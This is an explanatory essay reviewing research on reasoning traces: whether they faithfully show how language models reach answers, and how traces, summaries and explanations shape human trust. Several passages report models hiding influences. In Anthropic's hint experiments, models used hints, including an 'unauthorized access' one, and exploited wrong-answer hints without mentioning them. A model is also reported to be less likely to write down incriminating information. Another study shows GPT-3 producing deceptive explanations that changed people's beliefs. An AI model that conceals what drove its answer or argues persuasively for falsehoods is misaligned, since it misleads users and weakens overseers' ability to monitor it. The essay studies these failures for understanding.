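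Levy and colleagues call their test a lower bound on the mismatch between readers' interpretation and the model's process. They reason that picking out one influential step is easier than finding all of them, which a full reconstruction would require. That is fair for dependence as they define it, but it doesn't show that readers understand even less of the trace in general, because dependence between sentences is only one part of understanding. A reader who can't tell which sentence prompted which may still see that the model took "increased by 150%" to mean two and a half times the original value, and can then decide whether that interpretation is right.

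However, the experiment undermines the common use of traces to explain why a model wrote something. Participants got claims like "the model wrote this because it had noticed that" wrong, and they were little more accurate when they thought more, had more education or agreed with other readers.

### Influences missing from the trace

In the deletion test, the influential step appeared in the trace, but some influences never do. In 2025 Anthropic tested for these by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. The researchers confirmed that the models had used the hints, then checked whether the traces mentioned them.

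Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader who takes length as a sign of openness would be misled.

In a second experiment, Anthropic trained models to exploit hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints in under 2% of their traces. Anthropic's example is a medical question about what increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. A layperson would see an argument about diet and have no sign that the answer came from a hint.

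Newer models have produced very different figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on open models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. With these models, readers would nearly always have learned of the hint from the trace, but hardly ever from the answer alone. A summary of the trace could reveal the hint at any rate between those two, depending on what the summarizer kept.

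The two studies used different questions, hints and scoring methods, so their results don't show that traces became far more honest in a year. Scoring alone makes a big difference. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to judge whether a trace acknowledged the hint, and one gave an overall rate of 69.7% while the other gave 82.6%. The results differed most for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, where it can be hard to tell whether a polite phrase counts as an admission. The study also gives Anthropic's earlier figure for Claude as 39%, while Anthropic's own account gives 25%. Progress has also been uneven, since OpenAI reported that its closed model Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information.

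*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. No text can list everything that affected an answer, and a trace that omits one influence may still report others accurately. The study tested small models without specific training in reasoning, so it is better evidence that the hint test can be too strict than that today's traces are complete. But a reader deciding whether to believe an answer will care a great deal about some omissions, surely including the fact that someone told the model the answer.

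### The argument against calling it thought

Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University object most strongly to treating traces as explanations. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop using the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace", and say they prefer "intermediate tokens". The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976, according to Quanta Magazine. He warned colleagues against naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understood something, and suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone was still convinced.

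Kambhampati and colleagues point out that training typically rewards only the final answer. They argue that the intermediate text may sound human simply because the model learned from human writing. Their example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek celebrated in R1's traces. A person says "aha" when something in their mind has just changed, but when R1 writes it, they argue, the only difference at the next step is that the model's input contains one more token.

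That is correct but incomplete, because one more token can matter. In Levy's sprint example, a sentence with no mathematical content changed what the model wrote next. Phrases like "hmm" and "wait" may well have a function for the model, though not the one a human reader would assume.

Their experimental evidence comes largely from mazes. They trained models to find a path through a maze, using examples that contained the maze, the steps of a standard search algorithm called A*, and the path it found. A program can check every one of these steps, which is impossible with R1's rambling English. The trained models often found correct paths after invalid steps, and whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

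The team then trained other models on examples in which each maze came with the working for a different maze. These models did as well as the first models or better, though they should have done badly if the content of the working mattered. Accuracy fell only when the training examples mixed correct and swapped working. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, but that the pattern needn't make sense to people.

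A model can write a long trace for an easy problem, although many users take a long wait and a long trace as signs of a hard one. In another experiment, researchers gave a model trained on complicated mazes an open space with no walls. The model often wrote extremely long working and still failed.

These results show that a model can benefit from text whose content is wrong, but not that large language models ignore the content of their own traces. The maze models learned a single task in a rigid format, while R1 learned from a wide range of human writing, in which the steps of an argument usually lead to its conclusion. The team also found that small language models trained on wrong working could answer questions correctly. That makes the maze results more likely to apply to large language models but doesn't establish that they do.

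OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind its model's 2026 solution to a famous geometry problem. Two human experts produced the summary using another OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could check this because OpenAI had published the chain of thought. The proof demonstrates the model's ability, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the original trace was a readable record of how the model reached the proof.

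Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They accept that intermediate text improves answers and that some passages may happen to make sense as reasoning. They advise checking the answer itself rather than using such passages to decide whether it is right. This advice is sound but hard for non-experts to follow, because they lack the expertise to check the answer themselves.

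### The traces people find clearest

The reasoning traces that most help a model are not necessarily the ones people find clear. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of text: R1's full traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and short, correct derivations that a program assembled from the relevant facts. They trained four small models on each kind, using questions about which events happened at the same time. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's full traces.

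Participants also rated the texts on a five-point scale. Each of these four kinds of text was rated by 25 people, though the paper gives the number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in others. R1's traces scored lowest on every measure of clarity. Average agreement with "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" was 3.46 for R1's traces, 4.55 for the summaries and 4.56 for the program's derivations. (The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings must be a whole number.) Readers also found R1's traces much more demanding, rating them 4.65 against 2.87 for the summaries.

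Readers agreed more strongly that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps" in the summaries (4.54) than in the full traces (3.33), although a summary of under 100 words has to leave out most of the trace. The derivations scored highest for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion (4.86), even though a program had written them by picking facts out of the passage, without access to any model's reasoning.

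People were rating how well the text supported the answer, since they had no way of knowing how well it described the model. Participants in Levy's test had to find the influential steps instead of rating the text, and they failed even with R1's full text in front of them. A company that chooses its display by asking users which version helps them understand the model will therefore tend to pick the tidiest text, even if it isn't the most accurate.

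### When traces are informative

Traces still have value despite these findings. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the text as an important part of the process that produces the answer and accepts that people can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps, but denies that it faithfully explains the computation. All three can be true of the same trace, which helps reconcile the findings. Similarly, a shopping list influences what someone buys and makes sense to a stranger, but doesn't explain why the shopper wanted those items.

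The best argument for reading traces is that a model depends more on its written steps when a problem is long. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation of its hint experiment. The questions were easy enough for the models to answer without the trace, and Anthropic notes that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning. Levy's arithmetic problems were also easy enough to answer without written steps, so both experiments probably make traces look less informative than they are on the hardest tasks.

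Traces can also help people predict what a model will do. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends using everyday words such as "goal" and "deceive" because they help with prediction. An observer who works out an agent's goal from the first half of its run can forecast the second half far better than one who doesn't. The study uses traces as an additional source of insight and finds them very useful for understanding and predicting the agents' actions. But the traces fluctuate a lot, and it is often hard to tell from them whether an agent held a particular belief at a particular moment or did something on purpose.

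That level of confidence seems about right for a researcher who can compare many traces with what the agents then did, as OpenAI's investigators could after the Hugging Face attack. A person who asks a chatbot one question has a single trace and an answer they can't check. They can see which facts and methods the model wrote down, and may spot one that is wrong. They have much less reason to trust their impression of which facts decided the answer, or that nothing else did.

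### Attributing a mind to the model

Traces are full of phrases that people use when they think aloud, such as "let me see", "wait" and "I might be wrong". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this style invites users to treat the system as a thinking being. On this account, the style makes the model seem capable of judgment, and people defer to it if they also believe that its judgment is better than their own. Few people would let just anyone calculate a dose of medicine, for example, even though they agree that other people have minds. The paper offers this as a theory and reports no experiment.

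In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) had 123 people in South Korea read 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus and rate how conscious the AI seemed in each. The researchers had separately scored the passages on eight features, and these features reliably predicted the ratings of 82 participants. Thirty-nine people gave higher ratings when the AI reflected on its own internal states, and 35 did so when it expressed emotions. Thirty-nine gave lower ratings when it displayed factual knowledge.

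Logical reasoning was also one of the eight features, but it was not among the strongest influences. Readers may therefore see little sign of a mind in a trace that steps through a calculation, and more in one where the model comments on its own confusion. However, the passages came from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, which did not produce reasoning traces, and some of those conversations dealt with the AI's inner life. A line such as "Wait, let me recheck that sum" is a much milder kind of self-reflection than that.

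Participants who knew more about language models, or used them more often, thought it more likely that the AI was conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a similar link between familiarity with AI and attributing consciousness to it among Americans. These are correlations, and they could arise because people who already find chatbots lifelike use them more.

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of displayed thinking. In the study, 234 Americans told a chatbot about a bad habit and a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before its advice appeared. The text was a first-person statement of good intentions, which promised emotional support to one group and expert guidance to the other. A third group saw no thinking. The chatbot generated advice for all three groups from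 the same instructions.

People who saw the emotionally supportive text rated the chatbot as warmer, at 4.71 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.01 among those who saw no thinking. People who saw the expert text scored it higher on understanding and trust, at 71.6 out of 100 compared with 61.7. Neither text made it seem significantly more competent. In their comments, several people in the supportive group compared the chatbot to a friend, and one wrote that the pause "made the conversation feel more real and human". Others found the same display patronizing or fake.

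The researchers instructed a model to write the text in the panel, which described the chatbot's values without working on the problem, so it was not a reasoning trace. People who saw it also had to wait five seconds while an animation played, so part of the effect may come from the pause, which several of them mentioned. At the end, the researchers asked everyone how strongly they believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and the three groups did not differ. The researchers used this to confirm that the groups were comparable. But because the question came after the conversations, the result also suggests that a chatbot can seem warm and human for a few minutes without changing what people believe about chatbots.

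Writing style probably matters more than other features of the display. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs of an investment-advice chatbot that differed in name, picture and writing style. Human-like writing did the most to make the chatbot seem human, but the effect was small. The choice of design accounted for under 2% of the variation in people's ratings.

Seeming human and seeming reliable are also partly separate. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), which covered more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people, a warm manner made a model seem more human and more trustworthy, while a competent manner increased trust without making the model seem more human. A dry, orderly summary might therefore lead people to trust a model even if they don't think it has a mind. They might also see signs of a mind in a trace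 full of "hmm" and "wait" but not trust the model much. Separating the two effects would require showing people the same trace with and without those phrases, which none of these experiments did.

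## What earlier research found about explanations and trust

Years before reasoning models existed, researchers began testing whether explanations make people trust AI too much. Most of these experiments come from explainable AI, a field that studies how to help people understand why an AI system made a particular decision.

### The hopes behind explainable AI

Each system in those experiments did one job, such as predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan or whether a hotel review was fake, and returned a label or a number. Palod and colleagues describe such systems as reliable but opaque, so the aim was to get people to trust them even though they didn't communicate in ordinary language.

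*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) lists several ways researchers expected explanations to build trust. Explanations would help users see the system as having beliefs and goals, give users and the system common ground, and let users evaluate the logic of a decision. Users who can evaluate the logic should also trust the system less when the logic is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the hope that a person will become skeptical when an explanation doesn't make sense.

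The most common explanations showed feature importance, an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the result. If the AI had labeled a beer review positive, for example, a program might highlight the words that contributed most to that label, but the reader had to work out why those words mattered.

A highlight only marks words already on the screen, and the reader has to work out how they support the AI's answer. Reasoning text explains that connection in confident sentences, on any subject, and can bring in formulas and facts that the reader has never seen. It can therefore contain false statements or invalid steps, which a highlight can't, although a highlight can still be unhelpful.

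### Explanations with no content

A 1978 psychology experiment suggested that people respond to the mere form of an explanation. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw real ones, such as how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The last ten saw sentences such as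 "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Two of the ten people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The difference in stated trust is large enough that chance is an unlikely cause. The salad result is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as four to zero would occur about 9% of the time if the explanations had no effect. One of the empty explanations also promised "the best result" from the recommended meal, and several participants cited this when explaining their choice, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the word "because".

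Other studies found that poor explanations can reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation with no content can raise trust in some settings, but probably only if it seems reasonable to the reader.

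### Agreement with right and wrong answers

By 2020 many studies had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, while the AI managed 87%. People with the AI's help reached 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

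Bansal and colleagues therefore gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Their experiments had 1,626 participants and three tasks. In two, people decided whether a beer or book review was positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered multiple-choice LSAT questions, on which the AI was right 65% of the time and unaided people 67%.

One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually highlighted text. For the LSAT questions, a member of the team wrote arguments of up to two sentences, based on a test-preparation book, because no program of the time could write a reasonable explanation. The book had no arguments for wrong options, so the team member made up convincing ones in the same style. These arguments are the explanations in the study most similar to what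 chatbots now display.

People working with the AI scored higher than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably raise the average score. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out. Both effects were weaker when the display also explained the second most likely answer, but overall accuracy still did not rise.

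On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves and learned to discount its advice. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn this. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question usually gets no such feedback.

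In a sample of participants' comments, 17% of those who judged reviews said they had used the explanations to check the AI's answers, compared with 2% of those who answered LSAT questions, perhaps because arguments took more work to check. Participants rated explanations by human experts as more useful than the program's highlights, but the experts' explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

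The comparison group saw a confidence figure, a useful signal that most chatbots don't show. The study therefore shows that explanations added little when people already had that figure, but not how explanations compare with an answer shown alone.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. In most earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so accepting the answer was often a reasonable way to save time and not necessarily a sign that people are too easily persuaded.

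They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested one exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the display also highlighted a path to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, and no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often when they could see the path. Checking whether the path crossed a wall was much easier than finding the way out.

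Another group saw the same path written as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. The list contained all the information in the highlighted path, but readers had to trace it through the maze one step at a time. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and no one accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

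Earlier researchers had reduced overreliance with cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they use the AI's advice, for example by making them wait for it. The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without cognitive forcing. But the maze task was unusually favorable because every wrong answer came with a mistake that anyone could recognize, whereas every sentence in the explanation of a wrong diagnosis may look fine.

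Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in the earlier study were too easy to need an explanation, and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow. This would explain why the explanations didn't help, but not why people accepted more wrong answers. The list of directions ("left, up, right, up") was also hard to follow, but it left acceptance unchanged. This is probably because an argument, unlike a list of directions, can persuade someone who hasn't checked it.

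### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the study with the LSAT questions, generalized the idea in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which can take a long time to find but only a moment to check.

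Researchers sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when shown only the AI's answer and confidence.

This pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. One of the five successes, a trivia study, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the failures, noting that it didn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used.

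The same kind of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader doesn't need to check further. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, which may call the film terrible. A path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable but not that it is the nearest exit. To confirm that, the reader would need to see the shortest path to every exit.

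Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters when someone is judging a single answer. A mathematician could use DeepSeek V3's proof to confirm the answer to the integral, even though R1 had not solved it that way. Someone trying to learn how the model works would need a faithful explanation.

Even perfect checking has limits, because a person who rejects a wrong answer still needs to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell whether an AI's answer is right. The AI is right 10% of the time. Avery can solve 80% of the problems alone and Blake 50%, so their expected scores with the AI are:

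Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

A third person who could solve none of the problems would score 10%, but knowing which answers to reject could help them decide when to ask an expert.

They also object to treating every accepted wrong answer as bad judgment. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, the person should usually accept the AI's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. This is a fair objection to blaming the person, but researchers still need to count accepted wrong answers to learn whether an explanation makes them more common.

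These results are consistent if explanations reduce overreliance only when a wrong answer comes with a mistake that readers can recognize and can find with much less effort than solving the problem would take. Otherwise, explanations may have no effect or, if they are persuasive, may lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. The table applies this condition to the tasks used by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues.

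| Task and explanation | Effort to solve it alone | Effort to check the explanation | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | Low | Low | No change |
| Large maze, highlighted path | High | Low | Fell |
| Large maze, path in words | High | High | No change |
| Beer review, highlighted words | Low (about 17 seconds) | About the same, since the highlights don't settle the answer | Rose |
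| LSAT question, short argument | High (about a minute) | High | Rose |

### Longer explanations from language models

Language models could write an argument for any answer, so researchers no longer had to write them by hand. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested such post-hoc explanations on 301 people in the United States. The questions were trivia and multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and history. Each person saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

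The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgment scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that readers did not get from the explanations.

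A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But discrimination, or how well people's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy.

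People also gave lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to answers that began with "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings for which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, the ratings better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Overall, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

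Longer explanations don't always raise trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspect the explanations were too long or complex. Readers may find a hundred words thorough but several pages confusing, though neither study tested enough lengths to show where the effect might reverse.

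### Explanations that support false claims

People in the length experiment had little idea whether the answers were right. By contrast, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect beliefs people already hold. Its 589 American participants rated how true 20 statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. The researchers produced deceptive explanations by asking the model to complete "This is FALSE because" for true statements and "This is TRUE because" for false ones.

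Wrong labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Both groups received wrong labels, so this comparison is good evidence that the explanations themselves persuaded people.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. This finding, which the team had not preregistered, is harder to interpret because people who already believe a true headline can't raise their rating much when the AI agrees, but can lower it further when a deceptive explanation contradicts them. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model argued better for falsehoods.

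Danry and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of careful thinking were not measurably better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. People believed false headlines less when the claim would not have followed from the explanation even if the explanation were true. Some readers can apparently notice that a conclusion doesn't follow even when they can't check the facts, though the researchers found no such effect for true headlines.

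The researchers selected explanations that were relevant and not repetitive, so GPT-3's average output might have persuaded fewer people. A propagandist could select explanations in the same way, and newer models write far better.

### What carries over to reasoning traces

When people can't easily check an explanation, it can make them accept more answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in these studies are obsolete, but this finding should carry over best because it concerns readers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with explanations from a newer chatbot. The finding should apply most directly to reasoning summaries and post-hoc explanations, which are short, fluent arguments like the explanations for the LSAT questions.

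The older results support conflicting predictions about full traces, so traces needed their own experiments, which researchers have since run. A trace may contain the mistake behind a wrong answer, just as a highlighted path through a maze shows where it crosses a wall. A post-hoc explanation might leave that mistake out. But the mistake in a trace could be one line among thousands, in text even harder to follow than a list of directions through a maze.

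Doubt also appears differently in a trace than in a short explanation. Opening a short explanation with a statement such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. In a trace, such a statement is often followed by a check and further reasoning, as in R1's trace for the integral. Readers could take this as a sign of uncertainty or of careful work, and the older studies don't show which is more common.

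The length results only cover explanations of up to about a hundred words, and traces are usually far longer. Readers find full traces less clear than summaries, so full traces might lower trust, as the image classifier's poor explanations did, or readers might not read them.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. The same control would be useful for traces. If a page of filler raises trust as much as a trace does, people are responding to the presence of text rather than the reasoning in it.

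## Whether seeing the reasoning makes people accept wrong answers

In some experiments, people accepted more of a language model's wrong answers when they could see its reasoning text. In others, they accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones as they did without it. The effect seems to depend partly on the kind of text and partly on what readers already know.

### Five groups, eight answers

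Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing full traces with the shorter texts that most companies show. They assigned high-school graduates to five groups of 25. Everyone judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of text:

- R1's full trace
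- a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

DeepSeek V3 wrote both kinds of explanation. The prompt for the two-sided version didn't indicate whether R1's answer was correct, so V3 had to argue against correct answers too. R1 had solved the integral from the Indian entrance exam correctly, and to argue against its answer, V3 mostly listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as a sign error near the end that would have given π²/4 + 2 (option B).

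| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

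People who saw only the answers accepted right and wrong ones at similar rates, so they did little better than guessing. Those who also saw the trace accepted many more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as wide as it was for people who saw arguments on both sides. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4.

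### The abstract and the figures

People who saw the trace improved as much at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw the two-sided explanation, and their acceptance of wrong answers didn't rise. But the paper's abstract states that only the two-sided explanation really improved this ability. It calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct.

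The introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer-only condition. But the answer-only group had the most false trust by the paper's own formula, shown in the last column of the table. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't judge an answer shown on its own. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the texts shown to the other groups gave readers something useful.

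People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation. The paper also describes it as the only text with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary did this too, by smaller margins.

None of these comparisons is very precise. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The two-sided explanation's 7-point advantage over answer-only on wrong answers and the 4-point rise with the one-sided explanation are both well within that margin. The trace's effect of nearly 15 points on right answers is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it is one of many comparisons in the study. The trace's effect on discrimination is also about 15 points, but the margin of error there is about 19 because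 the figure combines four uncertain percentages.

Discrimination was higher with each of the four texts than with none, but all four comparisons use the same answer-only group of about 25 people. If that group happened to be unusually bad at judging answers, every text would look helpful.

The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied from person to person. Two of the shared problems had wrong answers, so each accounts for a quarter of all judgments of wrong answers. An unusually convincing or clumsy trace for either problem could have shifted the result by several points.

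The study therefore gives no good evidence that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it gives a little evidence that traces help people recognize right ones.

### Choosing between a trace, a summary and both sides

Most companies show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. People who saw the full trace accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw a summary. Both differences are within the margin of error, so summaries may make laypeople slightly worse at judging answers or may make no difference. The summaries in this comparison were short, and GPT-4o mini wrote them from the reasoning of a different company's model. Summaries in commercial products may be better or worse.

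The choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time and that people accept answers at the same rates as in the experiment. For every 1,000 answers:

| | Right answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 544 | 54 |
| Trace | 675 | 54 |
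| Two-sided explanation | 609 | 47 |

Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation prevents 7 mistaken acceptances but leads people to reject 66 more right answers. It is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about mixing medicines, but probably not for homework that a teacher will mark. When half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, the two-sided explanation is better even if a mistaken acceptance is only slightly worse than a mistaken rejection. The calculation is rough because people who knew that an AI was usually right would probably accept more of its answers.

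### What readers knew about the problem

The next table shows how often people judged R1's answer correctly, depending on whether they had said beforehand that they could solve the problem.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
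| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer judged the most answers correctly when they saw no explanation. They judged fewer correctly with the trace and fewer still with the two-sided explanation, perhaps because doubts about a right answer unsettled some of them. This group probably made few judgments, because the team had chosen problems that participants would struggle with.

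People who couldn't solve the problem, or would have needed more time, judged more answers correctly with any of the four texts than with the answer alone, when they did slightly worse than chance. For those who couldn't solve it, the trace gave the highest accuracy of any condition. It also gave the lowest share of accepted answers that were wrong, 43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues nevertheless recommend two-sided explanations for people who aren't confident that they can solve a problem. Their figures support this for people who would have needed more time, but not clearly for those who couldn't solve the problem.

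People who might have solved the problem with more time did worse with the summary than with any of the other three texts. The paper suggests that a short account of the reasoning makes these readers especially likely to accept a wrong answer. But they did slightly better with the summary than with the answer alone, so the summary may just have helped them less than the other texts did.

### Readers who found the text helpful

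After judging each answer, people who had seen a text reported whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached the answer. They said it had for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces, even though a model that hadn't solved the problem wrote the one-sided explanations.

Half of the answers in the study were wrong, but people accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. Readers can use the paper's percentages to calculate how these judgments divided between right and wrong answers.

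| | Found it helpful: right answers accepted | Found it helpful: wrong answers accepted | Did not: right answers accepted | Did not: wrong answers accepted |
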